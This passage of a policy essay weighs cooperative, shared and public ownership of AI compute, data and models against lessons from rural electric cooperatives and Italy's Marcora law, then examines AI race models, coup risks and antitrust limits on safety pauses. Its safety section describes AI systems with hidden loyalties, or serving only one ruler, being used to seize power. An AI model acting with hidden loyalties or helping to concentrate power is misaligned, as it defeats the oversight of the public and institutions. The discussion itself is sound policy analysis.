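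Farmers also had to use enough electricity to keep the cooperative solvent, so the agency lent them money for household wiring and appliances. The economists Kenneth Lee, Edward Miguel and Catherine Wolfram, cited in Econ Focus, consider these loans crucial to the programme's success and note that other countries' electrification schemes often lacked them.

By 1943 the agency had lent $466 million, and its borrowers had built 380,000 miles of line for more than a million customers, according to Living New Deal's *Rural Electrification Administration (REA) (1935)*. More than 90% of farms had electricity by 1953, and fewer than 1% of the loans defaulted. Private utilities would probably have reached many of these farms eventually, but they had little reason to hurry until cooperatives began claiming the territory.

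Most of the cooperatives owned only the power lines and bought electricity wholesale, often from the same private companies that had declined to serve their members. If a utility asked too high a price, the agency could pay for a power station that the cooperative would own, and Econ Focus reports that this threat helped lower prices.

Many cooperatives later joined together to buy or generate power. The *Electric Co-op Fact Sheet* from NRECA, the cooperatives' national association, counts 832 local distributors and 63 wholesale suppliers, which together serve about 42 million people. Federal support has continued, and USDA (2026) reports $10.4 billion of investment in rural electric systems since January 2025.

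### Buyouts under Italy's Marcora law

Italy's Marcora law of 1985 helps workers take over a failing employer and run it as a cooperative. Since 1991, workers who lose their jobs have been able to collect their unemployment benefit in advance and invest it in the new firm. CFI, an investment company that is 98% state-owned, can match what they put in. It used to offer three euros for each euro the workers invested, until the European Commission objected that this was illegal state aid. The objection interrupted the scheme for years, and a 2001 reform cut the ratio to one to one. Workers also have a right of first refusal over an insolvent company's assets.

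If 30 workers invest €15,000 each, or €450,000 in total, CFI can add another €450,000. A newer scheme also offers an interest-free loan of up to five times CFI's stake, capped at €2 million, so the firm could start with €2.9 million. That can equip a small ceramics factory or buy perhaps half a dozen of the eight-chip servers that participants brought to the Covenant training run.

fi-compass' *ESF+ Study on Workers' Buyout* (2025) reports 342 worker buyouts in Italy, involving more than 10,000 employees. About 38% of the firms are still active, and the older ones lasted 18 years on average. Around 80% were in manufacturing.

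CFI's *Esame del disegno di legge C. 2911* (2026) reports a better survival rate for recent cases. CFI put €60.6 million into 99 buyouts between 2011 and 2025, about €21,000 for each of 2,936 workers, and only 22% of the firms have closed. But newer firms have had less time to fail, and CFI chose firms it thought would survive. CFI also estimates that the successful firms have paid taxes and social contributions worth at least eight times its investment. That overstates the gain to the state, because some workers would have found other jobs and paid tax anyway.

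A law like Italy's, which gives employees of insolvent companies a right of first refusal to buy the business, might suit struggling AI start-ups, since their main asset is often the staff. After Google hired Windsurf's chief executive and several researchers, the remaining employees might have used such a right to buy the company. But Windsurf still had a product that another start-up wanted to buy, so it might not have qualified as insolvent.

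### Why cooperatives are rare where capital is costly

Investors own most capital-intensive businesses, and in *The Ownership of Enterprise* (1996) the American legal scholar Henry Hansmann tried to explain why. A firm can belong to its investors, workers, suppliers or customers. Hansmann argued that the arrangement most likely to survive is the one with the lowest total cost, including the owners' costs of running the firm and everyone else's costs of dealing with it by contract. Farmers who faced a single electricity supplier had a lot to lose from dealing by contract, so owning the wires was worth the trouble.

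Cooperatives struggle to raise money from outsiders. An investor who puts $100 million into an ordinary company gets votes and a share of any growth in its value. A cooperative that keeps one vote per member and caps dividends can offer neither. Some laws allow a compromise. Since 1992, Italian law has let cooperatives raise money from investors, who together may hold up to a third of the votes.

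Members may also refuse to invest for the long term. Suppose a cooperative proposes new equipment that will cost each member $500 now and save each of them $200 a year for four years. It's a good investment, but a member who plans to leave after two years will save only $400 and vote against it. A shareholder could sell the shares to someone who expected the later savings, but most cooperatives only refund what a departing member paid in.

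Hansmann put more weight on how hard it is for owners to make decisions together. Electricity customers want nearly the same thing, a reliable supply at a low price. But in a compute cooperative, a hospital might want a guaranteed answer within a second, a university might want every chip for a month to train a model, and a member with no use for the chips might want to rent them to OpenAI. Any of them could lose the vote and still have to help pay for the result. Investors mostly agree on wanting a profit, which makes an investor-owned company easier to govern, even if its customers dislike the outcome.

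The German cooperative GAD, which ran data centres for cooperative banks from 1963, shows that shared computing can work for a long time if the members have similar needs. It grew by buying other firms and merged with a stock company, Fiducia IT, in 2015, according to Platform.coop's *The Promise and Perils of Cooperative Data Centers*. Merk (2026), in *Cooperative Data Centers*, concludes from the case that cooperatives tend to give up their legal form as costs rise and the market consolidates. In GAD's case the change was limited, because cooperative banks remained the main owners of the merged company.

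### A $10 billion cluster with a million owners

These problems all get worse when the asset is a large AI cluster. Suppose a cooperative wants a $10 billion cluster, roughly a quarter of the price of a one-gigawatt site, and banks will lend 80% of the money. The members would have to provide the other $2 billion, which is $2,000 each if there are a million of them.

The loan comes to another $8,000 per member, about as much as rural electric customers owed. The REA had lent $466 million by 1943, or up to $466 per customer, which is roughly $8,000 in 2020 prices. The main difference is how long the borrowers have to repay.

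| | Rural electric cooperative | AI cluster |
|---|---|---|
| Joining payment per member | $5 (almost $100 in 2020 prices) | $2,000 |
| Loan per member | Up to about $8,000 in 2020 prices | $8,000 |
| Time to repay | 25 years | 5 years |
| Yearly repayment on $8,000 at 3% interest | About $460 | About $1,750 |

A commercial lender might charge 8%, which would raise the cluster's repayments to about $2,000 per member each year. That is $167 a month before electricity, or about eight times the price of a $20 chatbot subscription. A government could lend at 3%, as the American government did to farmers, but the table shows that this would save each member only about $250 a year, because the cluster has to pay for itself in five years.

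If chips and other equipment made up $6.5 billion of the original cost, replacing them on the same terms would then require another $1,300 from each member. Even before that, a 31% fall in the equipment's resale value would wipe out the members' entire $2 billion.

Few members could use $2,000 worth of computing a year, so the cooperative would have to rent out most of its chips. Lenders would probably require a long contract with a large AI company before lending. A million people would then own the cluster, but OpenAI or Anthropic would decide what to train on it. Colossus 1 already has this arrangement, with SpaceX as the owner.

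### Cooperatives that pool data

Data needs much less capital. *Data Cooperatives* (Mendonça, Di Marzo and Abdennadher, 2025) defines a data cooperative as a member-owned organisation whose members contribute data voluntarily, decide together how to use it and share the benefits. A data trust instead gives control to a trustee with a legal duty to the people concerned, and a data union bargains with outside buyers for better terms.

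Joint decisions suit data partly because one person's records reveal things about other people. A genetic test reveals facts about relatives who never agreed to it, and a group photograph shows people other than the one who shares it. Nicole, Vance-Law and colleagues (2025), in *How Can Data Cooperatives Help Build a Fair Data Economy?*, call this the "shared-blanket" problem and argue that individual consent can't solve it. They prefer many small cooperatives to one large one. Their examples include a data exchange for American credit unions, a food platform in Kerala and a cooperative built around web browsing. They also think existing companies could adopt parts of the model, such as giving users a vote on data policy, without fully converting to cooperatives.

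Members of a large data cooperative would probably earn little. Google reportedly pays Reddit $60 million a year for its data, which would come to about 60 cents for each of the site's roughly 100 million daily users. Holding a member vote could cost a cooperative more than that per person. Specialists with rare data could earn more. If 2,000 radiologists sold a collection of annotated scans for $10 million, each would get $5,000.

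Cooperatives also struggle to raise money. Nexa (2026), an Italian research centre, presented a survey of 27 platform cooperatives, which run apps or websites that their users or workers own. Fourteen had raised no more than $100,000 since they began, and only three had raised more than $1 million. Their most common complaint was limited access to finance. New York's Drivers Cooperative, a well-known platform cooperative, lost 60% of its revenue in the first half of 2024 and had conflicts over its governance.

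Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence*, argues that a data cooperative can last only if a partner supplies it with compute. The paper builds on the work of the political scientist Elinor Ostrom, who studied fisheries and irrigation systems that their users had managed for centuries. Ostrom found that those that lasted shared several features, including clear membership, rules that the users could change, monitoring, and penalties that fitted the offence.

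Garrido-Merchán builds a grid with Ostrom's eight principles as columns and five things that people could hold in common as rows: data, compute, models, knowledge (such as benchmarks and software tools) and energy. The paper places ten types of organisation on the grid and rates how well developed each of its 40 cells is. Data cooperatives do well on member control and on sharing benefits, but they lack the computers to use their pooled data. Public compute schemes have the computers that data cooperatives need, along with good monitoring, but they give their users little say in the rules.

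AI cooperatives are weakest on penalties. They can expel a member who takes without contributing, but they have few milder options, and they can't expel an outside company that uses their open data for free. Some projects therefore attach conditions to their licences, though it is unclear how well they can enforce them.

Garrido-Merchán based the ratings on personal judgement and did not follow a sample of cooperatives to see which survived. Whether a data cooperative needs a compute partner also depends on its plans. One that only licenses records to AI companies needs hardly any chips, although the buyers then decide what to build. A patients' group that wanted a small diagnostic model might need 10,000 chip-hours, which it could rent for about $20,000. A permanent partner matters most to a cooperative that wants to keep running and improving its own model.

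### Compute pools and member-run services

READ-COOP, an Austrian cooperative, already develops and runs its own AI service, Transkribus, which turns photographs of old handwriting into searchable text. READ-COOP's *A cooperative to unlock our written past* reports more than 250 member institutions and individuals in over 35 countries, mainly universities, archives and libraries. Members vote on the cooperative's direction, and it reinvests all its profits.

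READ-COOP's members did not have to fund the original research, because Transkribus grew out of two EU-funded projects, the second of which cost about €8 million. The cooperative took over in 2019. Its members also have similar needs, as Hansmann's theory would predict. But owning a specialised model may not protect them for long. Transkribus (2026) acknowledges that general-purpose models are entering its field, so archives may soon be able to get good transcriptions from a company in which they have no vote.

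A much looser experiment began in June 2026, after an American export-control order led Anthropic to switch off two of its newest models for all users. Graze, which builds tools for the social network Bluesky, responded with co/core, which lets people run open models for one another on computers they already own. A new user gets a million free tokens. When someone spends 100,000 tokens, 95,000 go to the owner of the machine that did the work and 5,000 to a pool, which co/core divides among all active users each month. If members spent 200 million tokens in a month and 1,000 of them were active, each would get 10,000 from the pool.

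Users of co/core sign in with a Bluesky identity and keep their job records in their own accounts, according to Silicon Florist's *Another swing at collaborative compute comes in the form of CoCore* (2026). In principle they could take those records to another exchange, but no other exchange exists yet. Graze warns people not to use co/core for anything confidential. Graze calls it a co-op, but the rules Graze announced give users tokens and a dividend, but not votes. Because co/core relies on home computers, it is limited to small open models.

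Companies can pool scattered chips too. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that Boundless assembled a network of about 4,000 processors for cryptocurrency work and is now opening it to AI customers. The people who supply the machines can earn money without owning any part of Boundless.

The most practical proposal may be a cooperative of universities. In *An inference cooperative for academic AI*, the media scholar Schneider suggests that universities jointly run open-weight models for their students and staff, at cost. Member universities would elect the board, and students would choose their own representatives. The cooperative would rent servers at first and buy machines only once it knew how much its members used the service. Each campus could set its own instructions, such as telling a model to explain a calculation before giving the answer.

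Schneider used AI tools to estimate the cost and doesn't fully vouch for the results, but the rental figures make the idea plausible. Running ten copies of Kimi K3 on 640 chips would cost about $11 million a year at $2 per chip-hour. Twenty universities with 20,000 students each could cover that for $28 per student a year. Staff would cost extra, ten copies might be too few in exam week, and the universities would be responsible if a model gave a student dangerous advice.

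A cooperative like this would still have to ration its chips at busy times. Lovén argues that compute cooperatives make access depend on the rules for allocating machines instead of on capital markets. That is an improvement for a university that can't raise capital, provided the university has a vote on the rules.

### Shares for everyone

People can share in the profits of AI by owning shares in the existing companies. Anthropic went public on 19 November 2026 and sold 980 million shares at $83 each, according to the Associated Press's *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). The offering raised about $81 billion. The shares closed 17% higher on their first day, which valued the company at roughly $1.75 trillion, so the offering covered only about 5% of all shares. Even if each share sold had gone to a different household, those households together could not have outvoted the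 holders of the other 95%.

Anthropic also deliberately separated control from share ownership. In 2023 it created a trust whose members have no financial stake in the company, and gave the trust the power to eventually choose a majority of the directors. OpenAI's non-profit foundation likewise appoints the company's board, although it received only about 26% of the shares in the 2025 reorganisation.

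Universal basic capital would give everyone a stake, including people who can't afford shares. The Berggruen Institute, an American think tank, presents it as an update of Leo XIII's wish for more owners. *Pope Leo* (2026), published in the institute's magazine Noema, also attributes the idea to Leo XIV's encyclical. The passages it quotes give that reading little support, because they call for fair distribution from the outset, taxation and industrial policy, and don't mention giving each person a portfolio. The United States adopted a small version in a 2025 law, which puts $1,000 into an investment account for each child born between 2025 and 2028. The money goes into funds that track American shares.

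A public fund can hold the shares instead and pay everyone a dividend, as Alaska's oil fund has done since 1982. The size of the dividend depends on whether the fund owns the companies that make the profits. If four AI developers each kept $100 billion a year, as in Goldstein and Salib's imagined future, a fund with 10% of all four would receive at most $40 billion a year, or about $118 for each American. If chipmakers earned most of the money, the fund would receive more by owning shares in them.

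| Arrangement | Who receives the returns | Who gains access | Who decides what to train |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shares on the stock market | People who can afford them | No one new | The company's board |
| Universal basic capital | Every account holder | No one new | The board, with fund managers casting most small holders' votes |
| Public wealth fund | Citizens, through dividends or lower taxes | No one new | The board, with some influence for the fund |
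| Data cooperative | Members | Whoever the members approve | Usually the buyer of the data |
| Inference cooperative | Members, through lower prices | Members | The developer of the open model, though members can adapt it |

A public fund could use its votes to influence AI companies. Norway's oil fund owns about 1.5% of the world's listed shares and regularly votes against managers, but a stake that size rarely decides a vote. A fund that owned 30% of one laboratory could have much more influence. In practice, that power would belong to the officials who ran the fund and the politicians who appointed them, unless citizens had some way to instruct them.

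### The best layer for a cooperative

Cooperatives have the best chance in inference and applications, where they can copy rural electric cooperatives. Members would own the service they use directly, rent chips wholesale and run open models that others have paid to train. They could leave a bad supplier, and because they would rent the chips, they would not lose their savings when a new one came out. Data cooperatives also fit here if their members share a profession or an illness and want a tool for it.

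Data centre buildings might suit cooperatives too. A site and its grid connection last long enough to be financed with a 25-year loan, and the tenants could bring their own chips. Platform.coop suggests that local residents could own a data centre and share the profit, as some communities do with wind farms, and could reduce its power or water use when the town needed more. The residents would still have little say over what the tenants trained.

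Governments would have to offer something like the American and Italian schemes for cooperatives to spread beyond a few enthusiasts. Matching capital would address the shortage of funds that platform cooperatives complain about most. A fund that gave 100 cooperatives $2 million each would cost $200 million, slightly less than the EU has offered for the first phase of a single large gigafactory. Countries without a suitable legal form would need their own model law, and groups that sell data would need an antitrust exemption with limits like those in Capper-Volstead. An indivisible reserve on the Italian model would make members less likely to sell a successful cooperative to a company such as Microsoft.

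The cooperatives would also need a reliable wholesale supply of computing power. Farmers could bargain with private utilities because the government was ready to finance a rival power station. Public compute could serve the same purpose if cooperatives had a right to buy time on it when commercial clouds were full or charged too much.

A cooperative that ran other people's models would depend on companies such as Moonshot to keep publishing them. Electric cooperatives dealt with a similar dependence by forming larger cooperatives to generate power. Training Apertus used about $12 million worth of chip time, so 100 AI cooperatives could fund a training run of that size with $120,000 each. They would also have to pay for staff and experiments, and agree on what to train.

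## What spreading control would do to safety

A hundred cooperatives that jointly trained a model like Apertus would add little danger, because the leading laboratories have long had more capable models. Adding developers at the frontier is riskier. If a law helped ten more companies match Anthropic and OpenAI, each might cut its safety testing to keep up with the others, and a dangerous model could leak from any of them. But leaving frontier AI to a few companies is also dangerous, because the people who control it could become too powerful for markets, courts or voters to restrain.

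### Why rivals give up caution

The standard model of an AI race comes from *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) restates it. Each firm has a capability and chooses a safety level, both between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a firm down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level. The firm with the highest score wins the race, and its safety level is the probability that the world avoids a disaster.

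Suppose the leader's capability is 0.8, its closest rival's is 0.6, and both know this. If the leader chooses a safety level of 0.3, its score (capability minus safety) is 0.5, and the rival can win with any safety level below 0.1. A rival that thinks losing is as bad as a disaster will do that. To stay ahead, the leader can therefore choose a safety level of at most 0.2, the gap in capability, which leaves an 80% chance of disaster.

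Sharing the winner's gains makes it easier for the leader to be cautious. If a losing rival still got half the value of winning, the leader could choose a safety level of 0.4. The rival could then win only with a safety level below 0.2, which would give it less than a 20% chance of the whole prize. That is worth less than the 40% chance of half the prize it would have by letting the leader win.

More rivals usually mean a smaller gap between the two most capable firms. If capabilities are spread randomly between 0 and 1 and losing is as bad as a disaster, the gap averages 1/(n + 1) with n firms. The average risk of disaster is 67% with two firms, 83% with five and 91% with ten. A firm with no rivals could take every precaution, so the first few competitors add most of the risk. These percentages aren't forecasts, but they imply that going from five frontier developers to ten would add much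 less risk than going from one to two.

The model assumes a single winner and no punishment for carelessness. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) relaxes both assumptions. Suppose a careless firm works twice as fast as a careful one and so takes two-thirds of the market, instead of the half it would get by being careful. If there is more than a 25% chance that customers find out and abandon it, its expected share falls below half, and it does better by being careful.

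The basic mechanism has some experimental support. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants who were losing a simulated race chose unsafe development more often, and they also responded to their opponents' earlier choices. A game is only weak evidence of how companies that face regulators and lawsuits would behave.

### A race with three laboratories

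Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models the period between AI that can automate machine learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each laboratory decides how much of its compute to spend on making models more capable. Going slower gives safety research more time, but it also reduces the laboratory's chance of winning the largest commercial prize. A catastrophe at any laboratory ruins them all. A laboratory accepts another month of delay only if

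V ≥ Nr + κ(N − 1)π

- V is how much total hazard would fall if every laboratory took a month longer. Total hazard adds up the risk over the whole period, and a total of 1.39 means a 75% chance of catastrophe.
- N is the number of laboratories.
- r is the monthly cost of waiting for profits, 0.25%.
- κ measures how much a month's lead improves a laboratory's odds of winning. Gan sets it at 7.5%.
- π is the prize's share of the industry's value, which is half when there are three laboratories.

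With three laboratories, the threshold is 0.75% + 7.5%, or about 8.3%. It is so high because a laboratory that delays alone removes only a third of the hazard but takes the full loss from falling behind. If a binding rule delayed every laboratory equally, no laboratory's odds would change, and the threshold would be only 0.25%.

| Arrangement | Compute spent on capability research | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
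|---|---|---|---|
| Two racing laboratories | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Three racing laboratories | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four or five racing laboratories | 95% | 15 months | 81% |
| Three laboratories, no advantage in arriving first | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Three laboratories under a common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

The direction of these results is more reliable than their size. Gan took the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and chose κ so that three laboratories would spend half their compute on capability research. If the chance of catastrophe at that speed is 25% instead, the gap between racing and a common rule shrinks from 69 percentage points to 21. Gan also assumes that every new laboratory has its own compute. A law that split existing chips among more laboratories would slow each of them down, an effect the table leaves out.

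Some changes to the assumptions reverse the result. If extra time did nothing to advance safety research, delay would only prolong the danger, and even a common rule wouldn't slow anyone down. If every laboratory published its capability findings immediately, none could get ahead, and all would slow to the pace of the common rule. In practice, laboratories publish more slowly and less completely, and publishing also helps foreign rivals.

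The legal tools could therefore have opposite effects on safety. Splitting one frontier laboratory into two would add a competitor to the race, while rules that let customers switch easily would make arriving first less valuable. In Gan's model, halving κ cuts the three laboratories' research share from 50% to 8% and lowers the chance of catastrophe to 49%.

### Wider access to dangerous capabilities

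Having more developers also makes it more likely that one will release something the others consider too dangerous. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) calls this the "unilateralist's curse", because the least cautious developer decides for everyone. If each developer independently has a 2% chance of making such a release in a year, the chance that at least one does so is about 10% with five developers and 33% with twenty.

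A mistake in releasing a model's weights can't be undone, since people can copy the model and remove its safeguards. But open models already trail the best closed ones by only four to seven months in cyber security. Keeping the number of frontier developers small may give defenders those months to fix weaknesses, but it won't keep the capabilities scarce for long.

### Power without checks

Anyone who wants to abuse power today needs many people to cooperate, and some of them may refuse. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argued in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that advanced AI could remove this obstacle by doing the work of soldiers, officials and engineers. They described three dangers: AI systems that obey only the head of a state or company, systems with hidden loyalties, and a small group with exclusive access to the most powerful capabilities. Their remedies included giving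 several independent institutions access to those capabilities, so the paper supports spreading control on safety grounds.

Employees are still a check on AI companies. More than 1,200 of them signed a petition for an international system to slow development, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, resigned and publicly warned of the danger, as The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* reports. A company whose AI did most of the research would have fewer people who could resign or testify.

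The other checks could weaken too. A laboratory far ahead of its rivals wouldn't have to fear losing customers, and a regulator might depend on that laboratory's own AI to understand its systems. Gail Slater, a former head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, warned that a developer can impose its preferences on many products built on its model, and she saw competition as the best protection.

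Governments can still overrule AI companies. The June 2026 order kept Anthropic's newest models switched off for nearly three weeks, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. That is reassuring if the main worry is a company that ignores the law, but less so if the worry is a government abusing its power, because three laboratories would be easier to commandeer than thirty.

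Nobody has yet used AI to overthrow a government, so the case for this danger also rests on argument. A second or third independent laboratory probably adds much more protection than a thirtieth. Ten laboratories that rent computers from one cloud company could all lose access at once, so independence matters as well as numbers.

### What competitors may agree on

If racing is dangerous, laboratories could agree to slow down, but antitrust law may forbid that. Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts usually apply the "rule of reason", which weighs an agreement's benefits to competition against its harms. A few kinds of agreement, such as price fixing, are illegal *per se*, meaning that courts condemn them without considering any justification.

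Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, sorts possible joint acts by these rules:

| Joint act | Antitrust risk | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Agreeing to pause development or delay a release | High | Competitors would be restricting output |
| Setting a minimum price for safer models | High | Price fixing, even if the money pays for safety |
| Leaving businesses to one laboratory and consumers to another | High | Dividing the market |
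| Exchanging release dates or pricing plans | Considerable | Makes tacit collusion easier |
| Reporting incidents, testing each other's models, designing common tests | Low | Probably lawful under the rule of reason |

OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's public models in 2025. Testing unreleased models would reveal dangers earlier, but it could also expose a company's plans to its competitor.

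The legal risk of a pause depends on its design. Felstead considers four versions that Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed. A laboratory that stops on its own breaks no rule, because it has made no agreement with anyone. A contract to stop together carries the most risk. Laboratories might face less risk if each hired the same independent auditor and promised to pause whenever any model failed the auditor's tests, though one company's failure would still restrict another's output. A pause that the law requires is legally safe.

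Labs that agree to pause for safety reasons may still violate antitrust law. In 1978 an association of engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings, and the Supreme Court rejected that defence. Felstead (2026) adds in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that the commitments, inspections and penalties that make a pause work also help a plaintiff prove that an agreement exists.

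Felstead (2025) proposes several remedies:

- Congress could amend the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, which guarantees registered research ventures the rule of reason and limits damages to the actual loss, not three times that amount. The act doesn't cover restrictions on output, so Felstead would add an exception for transparent, temporary pauses in response to specific dangers.
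- Congress could exempt exchanges of information about AI risks, as it did for cyber threats in 2015.
- The agencies could replace their guidelines on collaboration between competitors, which they withdrew in December 2024.
- A laboratory could ask the Justice Department for a business review letter stating whether it intends to sue over a particular plan.

Guidelines and letters are quicker than legislation but weaker, because private plaintiffs and state governments can sue anyway.

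### The 2026 dispute over an exemption

The agencies began asking for views on new guidelines in February 2026, and the Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), a free-market think tank, urged them to protect cooperation on AI safety. The dispute grew in September, when Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, asked for an antitrust waiver so that laboratories could discuss joint limits on the pace of development. *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (Miller, 2026) reports that the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind endorsed versions of the idea within hours.

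Officials were much less enthusiastic. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson said companies that wanted both regulation and an exemption were asking for barriers to entry. Hanley and Rao (2026) called the request a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*. OpenAI's policy chief said the company didn't need a waiver for its safety talks with Anthropic and Google. According to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety As Industry Faces Pressure*, those talks seemed to be about cooperating on safety, not a general slowdown. The companies may therefore have been talking about different things.

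Perfil's *EE.UU. evalúa actualizar reglas antimonopolio ante los nuevos riesgos de la IA* reports that the Justice Department was considering updating its 2014 guidance on sharing information about cyber threats. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* notes that the guidance suits reports of attacks and vulnerabilities but doesn't settle whether rivals may coordinate their release dates. Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff proposed a narrow antitrust exemption for sharing information about loss of control, cyber and biological threats, and Chinese attempts to extract data. Lawmakers had reportedly added it to the annual defence bill by mid-September.

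Most of the antitrust experts surveyed for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption, though many wanted guidance. Fear of private lawsuits is reasonable, since a suit in September 2026 accused Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google of illegally agreeing to slow AI development, according to ABC15's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026).

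On 29 September, President Trump and six companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, outside audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The accord does not limit how fast they develop AI. In Gan's model, if every laboratory raises the share of its compute devoted to safety from 5% to 25%, the chance of catastrophe falls only from 75% to 54%. The laboratories respond by racing faster, which cancels part of the benefit. If they also follow a common rule on speed, the chance of catastrophe falls to 4%.

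### Widening access without adding frontier developers

Governments could leave training to a few companies and use equal-service rules or inference cooperatives to give many more people fair access to the models. This would not add companies to the race to build frontier AI, and ChatGPT's reach already shows that a few developers can serve a huge public. But access gives customers little power, as Windsurf's loss of Claude shows, and the people who direct the models would keep most of their power.

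In *Beyond Monoliths*, Quirke, Oozeer and colleagues (2025) propose that "router" programs send each question to the most suitable of thousands of models, using ratings from independent "judge" models. Several of the researchers work for Martian, which develops routers. They cite a theorem about juries, which implies that if three judges are each right 70% of the time and make independent mistakes, the majority is right 78% of the time. Models trained on similar text often make the same mistakes, which would reduce the benefit. Routing could give small developers more customers, but the hardest questions would still go to frontier models.

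Another design ties access to safety duties. A law could make public compute or a right to rent chips conditional on security standards and audits like those in the American order on Google's search data, though that order is still untested.

The duties could also grow with a developer's size. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), Anthropic's draft bill would cover only developers of very large models whose annual AI revenue exceeds $500 million or whose annual AI research budget exceeds $1 billion. These developers would have to test their models and let outside evaluators review them. A cooperative would avoid the cost of testing and review, but a small company with a dangerous model might avoid it too.

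A 2025 Senate bill would instead require government testing of any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. Grok 4 used about five times that amount and Apertus about a sixteenth. If better methods cut the compute needed by two-thirds each year, a developer could match Grok 4 while staying below the threshold about a year and a half later. Congress would have to approve any change to the definition of which models must be tested.

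Several countries or institutions could also own one frontier facility and vote on what it trains. In Gan's model, a shared frontier ends the race between its members, but not their race with outsiders. The members would need to prevent whoever ran the facility from taking control of it, for example by requiring several members to approve each major training run.

CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, shows that governments can share an expensive machine for decades, but it publishes its discoveries and they rarely have immediate commercial value. Urenco, a uranium enrichment company that Britain, Germany and the Netherlands set up under a 1970 treaty, is a closer comparison for a shared AI facility because its technology is profitable and dangerous. The three governments supervise it jointly and have kept it running for more than fifty years. But in the 1970s Abdul Qadeer Khan,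 who worked for a Dutch subcontractor, took centrifuge designs that Pakistan used in its nuclear weapons programme. A shared AI facility would have to protect files that are even easier to copy. Its members could each hold only part of a model, as Pluralis's contributors did, but training would then be less efficient.
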